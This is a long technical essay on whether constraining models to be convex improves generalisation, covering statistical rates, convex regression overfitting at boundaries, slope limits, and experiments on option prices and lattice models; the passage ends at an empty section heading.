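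That result holds for inputs in a cube. For inputs in a ball, when d is at least 3, the entropy of bounded convex functions rises to order ε^(−(d−1)), as Kur, Gao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Convex Regression in Multidimensions*. The cube is the natural case for images, since each pixel value has its own fixed range.

### The best achievable error

Suppose we want to estimate a function f from n training examples, each consisting of an input x and the value f(x) plus random noise. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case expected squared error, over all f in the class, as n grows.

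Metric entropy determines this rate through a trade-off. Suppose we choose a function from a set that covers the class to within ε. The nearest function in the set has a squared error of at most ε². Choosing among N functions costs about (ln N)/n in squared error when one of them is close to the truth. (The earlier bound on the gap was proportional to the square root of this, but it didn't assume that any function in the class was accurate.) If the entropy is ε^(−a), the two errors are equal when ε² = ε^(−a)/n, which gives a squared error of

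ε² = n^(−2/(a + 2)).

For Lipschitz functions a = d, so the rate is n^(−2/(d+2)). For convex Lipschitz functions a = d/2, so the rate is n^(−4/(d+4)), as Kur and colleagues also state. García and Petersen quote Stone's 1982 result that the squared error for functions with k bounded derivatives is n^(−2k/(2k+d)). This agrees with both rates, since k = 1 gives the Lipschitz rate and k = 2 gives the convex one.

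The table gives both rates, ignoring constants.

| Inputs (d) | Examples (n) | Lipschitz | Convex Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00063 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.993 | 0.986 |

Convexity has the same effect on the rate as halving the number of inputs. For example, convex functions of ten inputs have the same rate as Lipschitz functions of five. With ten inputs, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10¹² examples for Lipschitz functions and 10⁷ for convex ones.

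The last row corresponds to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Both rates are close to 1, which is no better than guessing for functions with values between 0 and 1. Even with convexity, an error of 0.01 would take about 10¹⁵³⁸ examples. These rates therefore can't explain why a convex network would do better on raw images. Networks can still learn from real images, which are far from the worst case, but the theory doesn't show how much convexity would contribute. The convex rate also assumes that the true function is convex.

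Classification can be easier than estimating a function when few inputs lie near the boundary between classes. García and Petersen study two classes separated by the graph of a function, with no noise in the labels. They assume that the probability of an input lying within ε of the boundary is at most a constant times ε^γ, so a larger γ means a clearer separation. They prove that the worst-case error is at least of order n^(−γ/(γ+d−1)) for Lipschitz boundaries and n^(−γ/(γ+(d−1)/2)) for boundaries that are also convex.

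Convexity again halves the term that depends on the number of inputs, but the separation can matter more. With ten inputs and 10,000 examples, the expressions are 0.40 without convexity and 0.19 with it at γ = 1, and about 0.0004 and 0.0002 at γ = 50. With CIFAR-10's dimensions and γ = 50, they are still 0.84 and 0.71. These are lower limits on the error, and García and Petersen conclude only that convexity "could lead to a faster optimal learning rate".

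### What least squares achieves

The best possible method achieves the minimax rate, but the standard method, least squares, may not. Least squares picks the convex function with the smallest squared error on the training data. Kur and colleagues prove that, for inputs in a cube or another region with flat sides, least squares comes within logarithmic factors of the minimax rate when d is at most 4. When d is 5 or more, its worst-case error falls only as n^(−2/d).

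The reason is that least squares can use ever finer detail to fit the noise. At scale ε there are about e^(ε^(−d/2)) functions to choose from, and choosing among them can improve the fit to pure noise by about

ε × √(ε^(−d/2)/n) = ε^(1−d/4)/√n.

When d is below 4, this shrinks as ε shrinks, so fine detail contributes little. When d is above 4, it grows as ε shrinks, until it reaches its limit of ε. That happens at ε = n^(−2/d), the rate that Kur and colleagues prove. A method that chooses from a cover of fixed accuracy avoids this problem because it uses no finer detail.

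The same calculation is relevant to the generalisation gap because the average fit to pure noise is a version of Rademacher complexity, with normally distributed noise in place of random signs. For convex functions, this average is of order n^(−2/d) when d is at least 5. Repeating the calculation with the entropy of Lipschitz functions gives n^(−1/d). With ten inputs and 10,000 examples, these rates are about 0.16 and 0.40. Theory therefore predicts a smaller gap for convex functions when the number of inputs is moderate, but with CIFAR-10's dimensions both figures are above 0.99.

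Least squares does better when the true function has a simple form. Kur and colleagues show that if the function is convex and consists of k linear pieces, the error is at most of order k/n for d up to 4, and (k/n)^(4/d) for d of 5 or more. Least squares achieves these rates without prior information that the function is piecewise linear. The table compares the rates for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

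| Inputs (d) | Best method, worst case | Least squares, worst case | Least squares, 10 flat pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.16 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The logarithmic factors can be large, because their exponent grows with the number of sides of each piece. Even a single flat piece is hard to learn with convex least squares when the function has many inputs. If the true function is linear and d = 10, the rate is about 0.025, while ordinary linear regression has an error of about 0.001 when the noise has variance 1.

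Kur and colleagues prove the slow rate for functions that have about √n flat pieces and closely follow the bowl ‖x‖². They could not determine whether least squares is equally slow on the smooth bowl. For bounded convex functions on a ball, least squares achieves the best possible rate in every dimension, but only because that rate, n^(−2/(d+1)), is slower than the rate least squares achieves on a cube.

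*Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimators For Multivariate Convex Regression* (Kur and Putterman, 2022) gives the first efficient method that achieves the best rate on a cube for d of 5 or more. Earlier methods had to search covers whose size grows exponentially with a power of n. The paper proves that linear pieces on k simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, can approximate a convex Lipschitz function with a squared error of about k^(−4/d). Fitting k linear pieces to noisy data adds an error of about k/n. The two errors are equal at k = n^(d/(d+4)), which gives the best rate, n^(−4/(d+4)). With ten inputs and 10,000 examples, k is about 720.

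The right simplices depend on the unknown function, so the method uses simplices whose corners are data points. When the true function is the maximum of a fixed number of linear functions, the method's error falls almost as fast as 1/n, even for d of 5 or more. The method is efficient in the sense that its running time is polynomial in n, but the power grows with d. If the power were exactly d, the method would take about 10²⁰ steps on 10,000 examples with five inputs each. Kur and Putterman call it a proof of concept and think it would probably not work well in practice.

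### Capacity bounds for convex networks

The results so far concern all convex functions, while a real network has a fixed width and depth. There appears to be no bound from 2025 or 2026 on how much capacity a network of a given size loses when its weights must be non-negative.

Upper bounds for unrestricted ReLU networks also apply to convex ReLU networks, because the convex networks' hypothesis class is a subset of the unrestricted one. According to *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026), the VC dimension of a ReLU network with L layers of width w is at most of order L²w² log(Lw). With five layers of width 200, L²w² alone is a million, or 20 times the number of CIFAR-10 training images. This bound is the same with or without convexity, so it can't show whether convexity lowers the VC dimension.

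Very narrow convex networks have more specific bounds. The network with one unit per layer that Park and Kim use to represent the maximum of m linear functions has only (d + 1)m parameters. *Finding Regularized Competitive Equilibria of Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a family of convex networks that represents exactly the bounded Lipschitz functions of this form, though its guarantees for these networks assume that training reaches the lowest possible training error. Changing each linear function by at most ε changes their maximum by at most ε, so the entropy of this class is about (d + 1)m ln(1/ε). With ten inputs, 100 linear functions and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,500, compared with 10⁵ for all convex Lipschitz functions.

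A bound that grows with the number of linear pieces would greatly overstate the capacity of wide networks. For example, the function max{0, x₁} + … + max{0, x₂₀} needs only 20 hidden units, but it has a separate linear piece for each combination of signs of its inputs, or 2²⁰ (more than a million) in total.

Tarasov, Mokrov and colleagues (2025) cover wider convex networks in *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers*. Optimal transport is the problem of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest total cost. When the cost is the squared distance, the solution comes from a convex function, so researchers often use convex networks to find it. The paper trains a convex network together with an ordinary one and bounds the estimation error using Rademacher complexity. For networks of fixed size with bounded weights, this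 bound falls as 1/√n.

In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments with two and four inputs and between 100 and 20,000 examples, the error fell at about this rate or faster. But the ordinary network's contribution to the bound also falls as 1/√n, so any advantage of the convex network would have to come from the constants, which they do not compare.

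## Can a convex model still fit noise?

A convex function can fit random labels if the training points are in the right places. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle and each is labelled positive or negative by a coin toss. Joining the positive points in order gives a convex polygon. The straight line between two points on a circle runs inside the circle, so every negative point lies outside the polygon. The distance to the polygon is a convex function of position, zero at every positive point and greater than zero at every negative one. A classifier that labels a point positive when this distance is zero therefore has 100% training accuracy. The same construction works for any number of points, so convex polygons have infinite VC dimension.

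Convex functions can also take any numerical values at these points. A straight line can cut off each point xᵢ from all the others, so some linear function is positive at xᵢ and negative at the rest. Applying ReLU and rescaling gives a function hᵢ that equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other point. If the values to fit are y₁, …, yₙ and the smallest of them is m, then

f(x) = m + (y₁ − m)h₁(x) + … + (yₙ − m)hₙ(x)

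fits them all exactly. None of the weights yᵢ − m is negative, so f is a convex network with one hidden layer of n units.

### Interior points

The construction works because no point on the circle lies among the others. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, which in the plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Any point x in the hull is a weighted average Σαᵢxᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Convexity then requires

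f(x) ≤ Σαᵢf(xᵢ).

If a convex function f is at most zero at the three corners of a triangle, it is at most zero everywhere inside. A classifier that labels a point positive when f is at most zero therefore can't label the corners positive and an interior point negative.

When points fill a region of the plane, most of them lie in the interior of their convex hull. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (Har-Peled, 2011) gives short proofs that the average number of hull corners for n random points grows at most like log n in a square and n^(1/3) in a disc. According to *Expected Size of Random Tukey Layers and Convex Layers* (2020), Rényi and Sulanke found that the average for a polygon with k sides is about (2/3)k ln n, plus a constant. For 1,000 points in a square, this gives about 18 corners, leaving roughly 980 interior points.

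With many inputs, interior points become rare. If each point has d independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of a point x is roughly d, while its dot product with another random point has mean 0 and standard deviation of about √d. The plane through x perpendicular to the line from the origin to x separates x from the other points unless one of them has a dot product with x greater than d. That threshold is √d standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that a given point exceeds it is about 8% with two inputs and about 10⁻²³ with 100.

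*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) quotes a related theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball. The probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to zero as the dimension d grows, provided N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that bound is about 10¹³ points.

Real images behave similarly. When Balestriero and colleagues described each CIFAR image by 10 random combinations of its pixel values, 89% of the test images fell in the hull of the 50,000 training images. With 20 combinations, 41% did, and with 30, 15% did. With all 3,072 pixel values, no test image falls in the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that test images stay outside even when the pixel values in every image are randomly shuffled, so the number of pixel values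 is enough to explain the result. However, the real images were much closer to the hull than the shuffled ones.

Although images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, they need not be interior. A single number, the angle, describes each point on a circle, for example, but none of those points is interior. In simulations with data from a curve, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of points needed to surround a new one depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

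A convex function's outputs on the training images set no upper limit on its output for an image outside the convex hull of the training images. Adding any positive multiple of a ReLU unit that is zero on the training images and positive on the new image raises the output there, while keeping the function convex and its training outputs unchanged. Two convex functions can therefore agree on every training image and differ by any amount on a test image outside the hull.

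### Convex separability

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convexly separable pair of finite sets, some convex ReLU network with a single output classifies every point correctly. An ordered pair of sets (X₁, X₂) is convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of X₂ and none of X₁. The order matters. If X₂ is a cluster and X₁ is a ring around it, a disc can contain the cluster without the ring, but no convex set can contain the ring without the cluster.

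They also bound the probability P that random sets are convexly separable. If X₁ has M points, X₂ has N points and every coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, then

P ≥ 1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)^d,

and P = 1 if d is at least M + N.

The formula gives the probability that, in at least one of the d coordinates, every value from X₁ comes before every value from X₂, so that a threshold on that coordinate separates the two sets. For a single coordinate, all orderings of the M + N values are equally likely, so the probability of this is M!N!/(M + N)!. When d is at least M + N, the proof instead uses a vector a whose dot product is 1 with every point in X₁ and −1 with every point in X₂. These conditions are M + N linear equations in d unknowns, and for random points they have a solution with probability 1.

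Both arguments separate the sets with a linear classifier, so the theorem doesn't show that convex functions can fit more than linear ones. The formula can also be very loose. With five points in each set, it guarantees a probability of only 3.5% with nine inputs, but the probability is 100% with ten inputs.

The theorem is almost uninformative for the CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. There are 5,000 training images of each, so M + N is 10,000, well above the 3,072 inputs, and the formula gives a lower bound of about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore tested the images directly by trying to rebuild every cat as a weighted average of all 5,000 dogs, with non-negative weights adding up to 1, and every dog from the cats in the same way. No image could be rebuilt exactly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the absolute errors in an image always added up to at least 52, or 0.017 per value,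 and in a typical example to 295, or about 0.1 per value.

No dog is therefore in the convex hull of the cats, so the hull separates the two classes and a convex network with perfect training accuracy exists. For each dog, some plane has that dog on one side and all the cats on the other, so a ReLU unit can be positive for that dog and zero for every cat. The sum of 5,000 such units, one for each dog, is positive for every dog and zero for every cat. This network has only about 15 million parameters.

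The test used the true labels, so it doesn't prove that a convex network could fit random ones. A large enough convex network could do so if every image lay outside the convex hull of the others. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the results for test images don't strictly imply this for training images. But both sets come from the same source, so probably very few training images are in the hull of the rest, and a large enough convex network could fit random labels on nearly all of them. A linear classifier could not, because by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can produce at most about one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings of 10,000 images with 3,072 inputs each.

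Training may not find such a network, even though one exists. Pfrommer and colleagues' convex network reached only 73.4% training accuracy on the cats and dogs, and they posed reaching 100% as an open problem.

### Convex regression

A solver can find the optimal solution to convex least squares (also called convex regression), unlike the training of a convex network, so it is easier to tell what convexity itself does and doesn't prevent.

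The solver only needs the function's value fᵢ and slope βᵢ at each training input xᵢ, where βᵢ is a vector with one entry per input. The problem is then to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)²

subject to fⱼ ≥ fᵢ + βᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.

The right side of the constraint is the height at xⱼ of the plane that touches the function at xᵢ, and a convex function never falls below such a plane. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, it has 11,000 unknowns and 999,000 constraints. The fitted function is the maximum of the n planes.

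If no training input lies in the convex hull of the others, the functions hᵢ above let a convex model pass through every observation, so the best fit also fits the noise. When the inputs have few dimensions, most training points lie inside the hull, and convexity prevents most of this overfitting, but not at the boundary.

### Overfitting at the boundary

In this example, the true function is zero everywhere and is observed at 101 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1. Every observation is 0 except one, which noise has moved to 1 or −1. The table gives the value of the best convex fit at the noisy point.

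| Position of noisy point | Observation | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 1 |
| Left end | −1 | −0.039 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.010 |
| Middle | −1 | −0.040 |

Convexity does not prevent a model from fitting an upward spike at the left end, but it nearly eliminates the effect of the noise in the other three cases. At the left end, the fit can start at 1, drop to 0 at the next point and stay there. Its slopes are −100 and then 0, so they never decrease, as convexity requires. An upward spike in the middle, or a narrow dip in either place, would require the slope to decrease.

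Raising a convex fit at its leftmost point only makes the first slope more negative, so the fit stays convex. If the fit were below the observation there, raising it to the observation would reduce the squared error without changing the fit at any other point. The best fit is therefore never below the leftmost observation. More data doesn't solve the problem, because there is always a leftmost point and its noise is often positive. It also makes the first slope steeper, because the next point is closer. With 1,001 points in the example, the slope would be −1,000.

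Ghosal and Sen (2016), in *On Univariate Convex Regression*, prove both parts of this result for one input. Liao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Overfitting Reduction in Convex Regression*, extend it to inputs in a cube of any dimension. They show that the fit is inconsistent at a corner of the cube, meaning that the probability that it misses the true value by more than some fixed amount doesn't go to zero as the number of examples grows. The slopes there are also unbounded. However large a number one picks, the probability that the slope exceeds it stays above a fixed positive level. Their proof uses the training point with the smallest sum of coordinates in place of the leftmost point.

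Liao and colleagues also simulated this with the function 1/x for x between 0.2 and 1, adding noise with variance 1. Over 100 repetitions, the largest error at any training point averaged 0.85 with 100 examples, 0.82 with 200 and 0.94 with 400. The largest error in the slope grew from 71 to 115 and then 270, although the true slope is never steeper than −25.

These results are compatible with the convergence rates for convex least squares, which concern average error and assume a limit on the functions' size or steepness. *Multivariate convex regression* (Han and Wellner, 2016) shows that such rates need a limit on size because of how the fit behaves near the boundary.

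With one input, the problem affects only the two ends. But with more inputs, a large proportion of the data can be near the boundary, as Mazumder, Choudhury and colleagues (2015) note in *A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants*. If points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, 10% of them are within 0.05 of the boundary with one input, 65% with ten and more than 99.99% with 100.

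### Limiting the slopes

As a remedy, Mazumder and colleagues propose limiting the length of every slope vector βᵢ to at most L. In the example with 101 points, a limit of 2 reduces the fitted value at the left end from 1 to 0.19, because the fit can no longer drop to zero at the next point, and staying close to the high observation would mean missing many of its neighbours. With 1,001 points, the fitted value falls to 0.062, so more data now helps.

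Liao and colleagues propose two variants. One limits the distance between each slope vector and a reference vector, such as the slopes from an ordinary linear regression. The other sets lower and upper limits on each entry of the slope vector. They prove that if the true function is convex and satisfies the limits, both fits converge to it over the whole cube, including the boundary. If the function is also differentiable, the slopes converge too.

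One can also penalise large slopes instead of forbidding them. *Subgradient Regularized Multivariate Convex Regression at Scale* (2020) reports that a suitable penalty lowers test error on simulated and real data.

Liao and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated function of three inputs. The function is concave, so a convex method can be used only after changing its sign. The table shows the mean squared error on new inputs, averaged over 50 repetitions.

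| Training examples | No limit | Slope penalty | Slope limit | Limit around reference | Lower and upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.231 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1.019 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 1.179 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

The comparison somewhat favours the restricted methods, which used a second dataset of the same size to choose their settings. But this can't explain most of the difference, since the unrestricted fit did far worse with 200 examples than any of the others did with 50. Its average error at 200 examples is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.179 ± 1.168, which suggests that a few very large errors account for much of the average.

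Overfitting of this kind has had practical consequences in Finland, where the energy regulator has used convex regression since 2012 to set cost incentives for electricity distribution firms. Liao and colleagues used 1,042 yearly observations of 86 firms. The model predicts a firm's controllable costs from the energy it supplies and its network length, customer numbers and capital stock. In the unrestricted fit, the estimated cost of one more customer had a median of €34 but a maximum of €19,887. Liao and colleagues attribute the extreme slopes to a few big firms at the edge of the data.

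They then fitted the models to the first nine years and tested them on the last four. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

| | No limit | Slope penalty | Slope limit | Limit around reference | Lower and upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training years | 1,133 | 1,384 | 1,721 | 1,619 | 1,626 |
| Test years | 111,255 | 1,775 | 1,748 | 1,716 | 1,645 |

The unrestricted convex fit had the lowest training error, but its test error was 98 times its training error. With a lower and an upper limit on the slopes, the two errors differed by about 1%. The reference slopes came from all years, including the test years, which may have slightly helped the method that used them. But the simple slope limit did almost as well without them.

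However, a slope limit might not stop a convex model from fitting every training image. In Pfrommer and colleagues' test, the absolute errors for each cat or dog added up to at least 52 over 3,072 pixel values, so the straight-line distance from each image to the hull of the other class is at least 52/√3072, or about 0.94. Dividing the distance to the hull of the cats by 0.94 gives a convex function that is 0 for every cat and at least 1 for every dog. Its slope is never more than about 1.07, so changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 would change its output by at most that amount. Random labels might require steeper slopes, because each group would contain both cats and dogs and the distances could be smaller.

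## Does convexity help when the true function is convex?

If the true function is convex, restricting the class to convex functions adds no approximation error, so any reduction in estimation error is a pure gain. Option prices are a natural test, because there is an economic argument that they must be convex. A European call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price K, called the strike price, on a fixed future date. If the asset is worth S on that date, the option pays max{0, S − K}.

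Suppose a trader buys one option with a strike price of 90 and one with 110, and sells two with 100. The combination pays 10 if the asset ends at 100, falling to zero at 90 and 110 and staying there beyond them. Since the payoff is never negative, the combination's price can't be negative either, or traders would be paid to take it. The options with strikes of 90 and 110 must therefore cost at least as much together as two with a strike of 100, which is the convexity inequality at the midpoint.

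*Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Dugas, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) builds this property into a network that predicts an option's price as a fraction of the strike price. The network's inputs are the time left and moneyness, the ratio of the asset's current price to the strike price. Its output has to increase with both inputs and be convex in moneyness.

Each hidden unit in this network multiplies one factor per input. The factor is a softplus, ln(1 + eᵘ), if the function should be convex in that input, and a sigmoid otherwise. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Exponentiation keeps all the weights positive. The output is convex in each chosen input separately, but unlike the output of the convex networks described above, it need not be convex in several inputs jointly. For example, x₁x₂ is linear in each input alone, but along the line from (0, 2) to (2, 0) it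 rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it is not jointly convex.

Multiplying the factors also imposes conditions that don't follow from the economic argument. For example, the curvature in moneyness can't decrease as the time to expiry increases. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard model of option prices, violates this condition when the asset's price equals the strike price. The true price could therefore be convex and still lie outside the class. Dugas and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that lower variance will make up for any added bias.

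### Simulations with a known function

Dugas and colleagues first tried to learn the function ζ(x₁)ζ(x₂)ζ(x₃)h(x₄), where ζ is softplus, h is the sigmoid and each input lies between 0 and 1. They used five training set sizes, from 25 to 400 examples, and three levels of noise. For each combination they trained 100 networks on different random training sets, kept the 50 that did best on validation data and measured their bias and variance on 10,000 new inputs. The table shows some of the results, in units of 10⁻⁴. Noise is given as a standard deviation.

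| Noise | Examples | Variance, ordinary | Variance, constrained | Bias + variance, ordinary | Bias + variance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 3.23 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 133 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 110 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 105 | 103 |

The constrained network had both lower bias and lower variance in all 15 combinations. At a noise level of 0.01, it reduced the total by 56% with 25 examples and by 10% with 400.

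These percentages probably understate the improvement, because the reported bias seems to include the noise. Noise of 0.01 has a variance of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the constrained network's reported bias at that level is always between 1.02 and 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. The bias is also slightly above the noise variance at the other noise levels. The paper defines bias as the distance from the noise-free function, which should not follow the noise so closely, so the calculation most likely used noisy values instead. If so, subtracting the noise variance leaves errors of 0.43 for the constrained network and 2.23 for the ordinary one with 25 examples, and 0.04 and 0.15 with 400. The constrained network's error would then be about a fifth of the ordinary network's with 25 examples and about a quarter with 400.

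The variance figures don't have this problem, since they only compare the trained networks with one another. With noise of 0.01, the constraints reduced the variance by a factor of 2.3 with 25 examples and 4.7 with 400. With noise of 0.1, they reduced it by only 9% with 25 examples and 18% with 400. The relative advantage persisted with more data but mostly disappeared with heavy noise.

The bias also fell, and the reason is less obvious, since a restriction usually raises bias or leaves it unchanged. Dugas and colleagues suggest that the choice of settings caused this. For each type of network, they used validation data to choose the number of hidden units and the strength of a penalty on large weights. An ordinary network may need settings that increase its bias to keep its variance under control.

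The test also strongly favoured the constrained network. Its hidden units have the same form as the true function, so a single unit can reproduce that function almost exactly, while the ordinary network has to approximate it with a sum of sigmoids. Some of the advantage may come from this match. The simulations don't isolate the effect of convexity, because the constrained network had to be increasing in all four inputs as well as convex in three of them.

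### Real option prices

Dugas and colleagues then used 43,518 prices of S&P 500 index options from 1988 to 1993. In one experiment they trained networks on the first half of 1988, chose the number of hidden units using the third quarter, and tested on the next two quarters. They compared four designs, each with and without constraints. The table gives the mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁴, for the networks with the lowest validation error.

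| Design | Constraints | Late 1988 | Early 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 1.27 | 30.56 |
| Ordinary network | Increasing | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Modelled on Black–Scholes | None | 1.27 | 31.43 |
| Modelled on Black–Scholes | Increasing | 1.98 | 3.25 |
| Products of softplus and sigmoid | None | 1.31 | 26.13 |
| Products of softplus and sigmoid | Increasing and convex | 1.97 | 4.19 |
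| Sums of softplus and sigmoid | None | 1.26 | 25.00 |
| Sums of softplus and sigmoid | Increasing and convex | 2.00 | 4.21 |

The unconstrained networks were more accurate in late 1988 but did badly in early 1989. The ordinary network's typical error rose from 1.1% to 5.5% of the strike price, while that of the convex network built from products rose from 1.4% to 2.0%.

This failure doesn't look like overfitting. The ordinary network's error in late 1988 was lower than its training error of 1.40, so a constraint had no generalisation gap to narrow. Dugas and colleagues suspect that the market changed in 1989 and that the constrained networks had learned relationships that still held afterwards.

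Convexity wasn't necessary for this stability. Networks constrained only to be increasing did slightly better in early 1989 than those also constrained to be convex. Making the ordinary, unconstrained network smaller also helped. Its errors were 6.06 with one hidden unit and 5.70 with two, but at least 27 with three or more. This problem didn't show up in validation because the validation data came from 1988, and the larger networks did better on them.

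Results over a longer period give some evidence that convexity helps. When Dugas and colleagues tested the selected networks on every quarter up to the end of 1993, the two convex designs did better than the two that were only increasing. But the designs also differed in their formulas, so convexity may not be the reason.

A second experiment used new networks for each year, trained on the first two quarters and tested on the fourth. The table compares the ordinary network with the convex one built from products, in units of 10⁻⁵.

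| Year | Training error, ordinary | Training error, constrained | Test error, ordinary | Test error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2.09 | 3.86 | 3.28 | 5.23 |
| 1989 | 9.10 | 9.31 | 51.39 | 48.22 |
| 1990 | 2.17 | 1.58 | 5.61 | 5.39 |
| 1991 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| 1992 | 3.46 | 3.27 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 1993 | 1.34 | 0.68 | 1.76 | 0.65 |

The constrained network had the lower test error in five of the six years, by margins from 4% in 1990 to 63% in 1993. But in four of those five years it also had the lower training error. A restriction that works purely by preventing overfitting would raise the training error, or leave it unchanged, while lowering the test error. That happened only in 1989. In the other four years the constrained network fitted the data better, perhaps because products of softplus and sigmoid suit option prices or are easier to train. In 1990 its test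 error was lower even though its generalisation gap was slightly wider, at 3.81 compared with 3.44.

### Adding convexity to models that are already monotone

A cleaner test adds only a convexity constraint to a model that already has to rise or fall with certain inputs. In *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran this test on five prediction tasks. Most of their constraints required diminishing returns, meaning that the output rises ever more slowly as an input increases. Such a function is concave, so its negative is convex and the restriction is equally strong.

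Shape constraints such as convexity have been described as tuning-free regularisation. A shape constraint is either imposed or not, whereas someone who penalises large weights has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by trying several values on validation data.

Their main models were lattices, which are look-up tables that interpolate between stored values. The simpler version adds up one piecewise-linear curve per input, and a curve is concave if its slope never increases from one piece to the next. The other version combines many small lattices that each take several inputs. The results table gives the mean squared test errors with and without the convexity or concavity constraint. The models without this constraint still had to be monotone in some inputs, except in the domain-name task.

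| Task | Training examples | Sum of curves, without | Sum of curves, with | Combined tables, without | Combined tables, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 109 | 10,727 | 10,593 | – | – |
| Puzzle sales | 156 | 8,270 | 8,189 | 8,838 | 8,315 |
| Domain-name value | 1,522 | 0.1150 | 0.1120 | 0.1109 | 0.1078 |
| Wine ratings | 84,642 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 4.85 | 4.83 |
| Search matches, a tenth of the data | 128,000 | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.662 | 0.661 |
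| Search matches, all data | 1,282,532 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

Most improvements were between 0 and 3%. The largest, 6%, was for puzzle sales, where the test data came from a later period than the training data. In one case the constraint raised the error by 3%, from 0.701 to 0.722, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that it never raised it when the training and test data came from the same source. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. On a tenth of the search data, the error of the combined tables had a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, larger than the change from 0.662 to 0.661.

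The improvements are small partly because an unconstrained model often learns roughly the right shape anyway. On the wine data, for example, both lattice models learned the expected relationship between price and rating with or without the constraint.

Gupta and colleagues also extended the convex networks of Amos and colleagues to allow a diminishing-returns constraint. The constrained networks did worse than ordinary networks on several tasks. The best constrained network had an error of 6,927 on puzzle sales and 6.21 on wine ratings, compared with 5,652 and 4.79 for the ordinary network. On car sales the constrained network was 3% better, but the test set had only 32 examples. On domain names the reported errors were 0.0022 for the constrained network and 2.00 for the ordinary one, but both were flukes. When Gupta and colleagues retrained each network 100 times, the constrained one did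 that well only five times and the ordinary one did that badly only six times.

One reason for the poor results may be that the networks imposed stronger conditions than the experts believed to be true. In a model that predicts the success of a party, for example, one might expect each extra guest to add less when the amount of wine is fixed, and each extra bottle to add less when the number of guests is fixed. The lattice models can impose just these two conditions. The constrained network also imposes diminishing returns when guests and wine increase together, which is much harder to justify. Nor can it force the output to increase with an input without making it convex or concave in that input.

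Kernel methods offer another way to add convexity without changing the rest of the model. They build a prediction from functions centred on the training points and limit its complexity with a norm ‖f‖. A smooth function of one input is convex if its second derivative f″(x) is at least zero everywhere. This imposes infinitely many conditions, and checking them only on a grid could miss violations between the points.

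Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2021), in *Handling Hard Affine SDP Shape Constraints in RKHSs*, avoid this by covering the range of inputs with small regions and requiring

f″(xₘ) ≥ ηₘ‖f‖

at the centre xₘ of each one. The number ηₘ is chosen so that f″ can't change by more than ηₘ‖f‖ within the region. If the condition holds at the centre, f″ is therefore non-negative throughout the region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits problems with few inputs. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó apply it to problems in econometrics, robotics and control, and say that shape constraints are generally most useful when there are few examples. The simulations of Dugas and colleagues fit this in absolute terms, since the error fell most with 25 examples.

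### Accuracy within the training range

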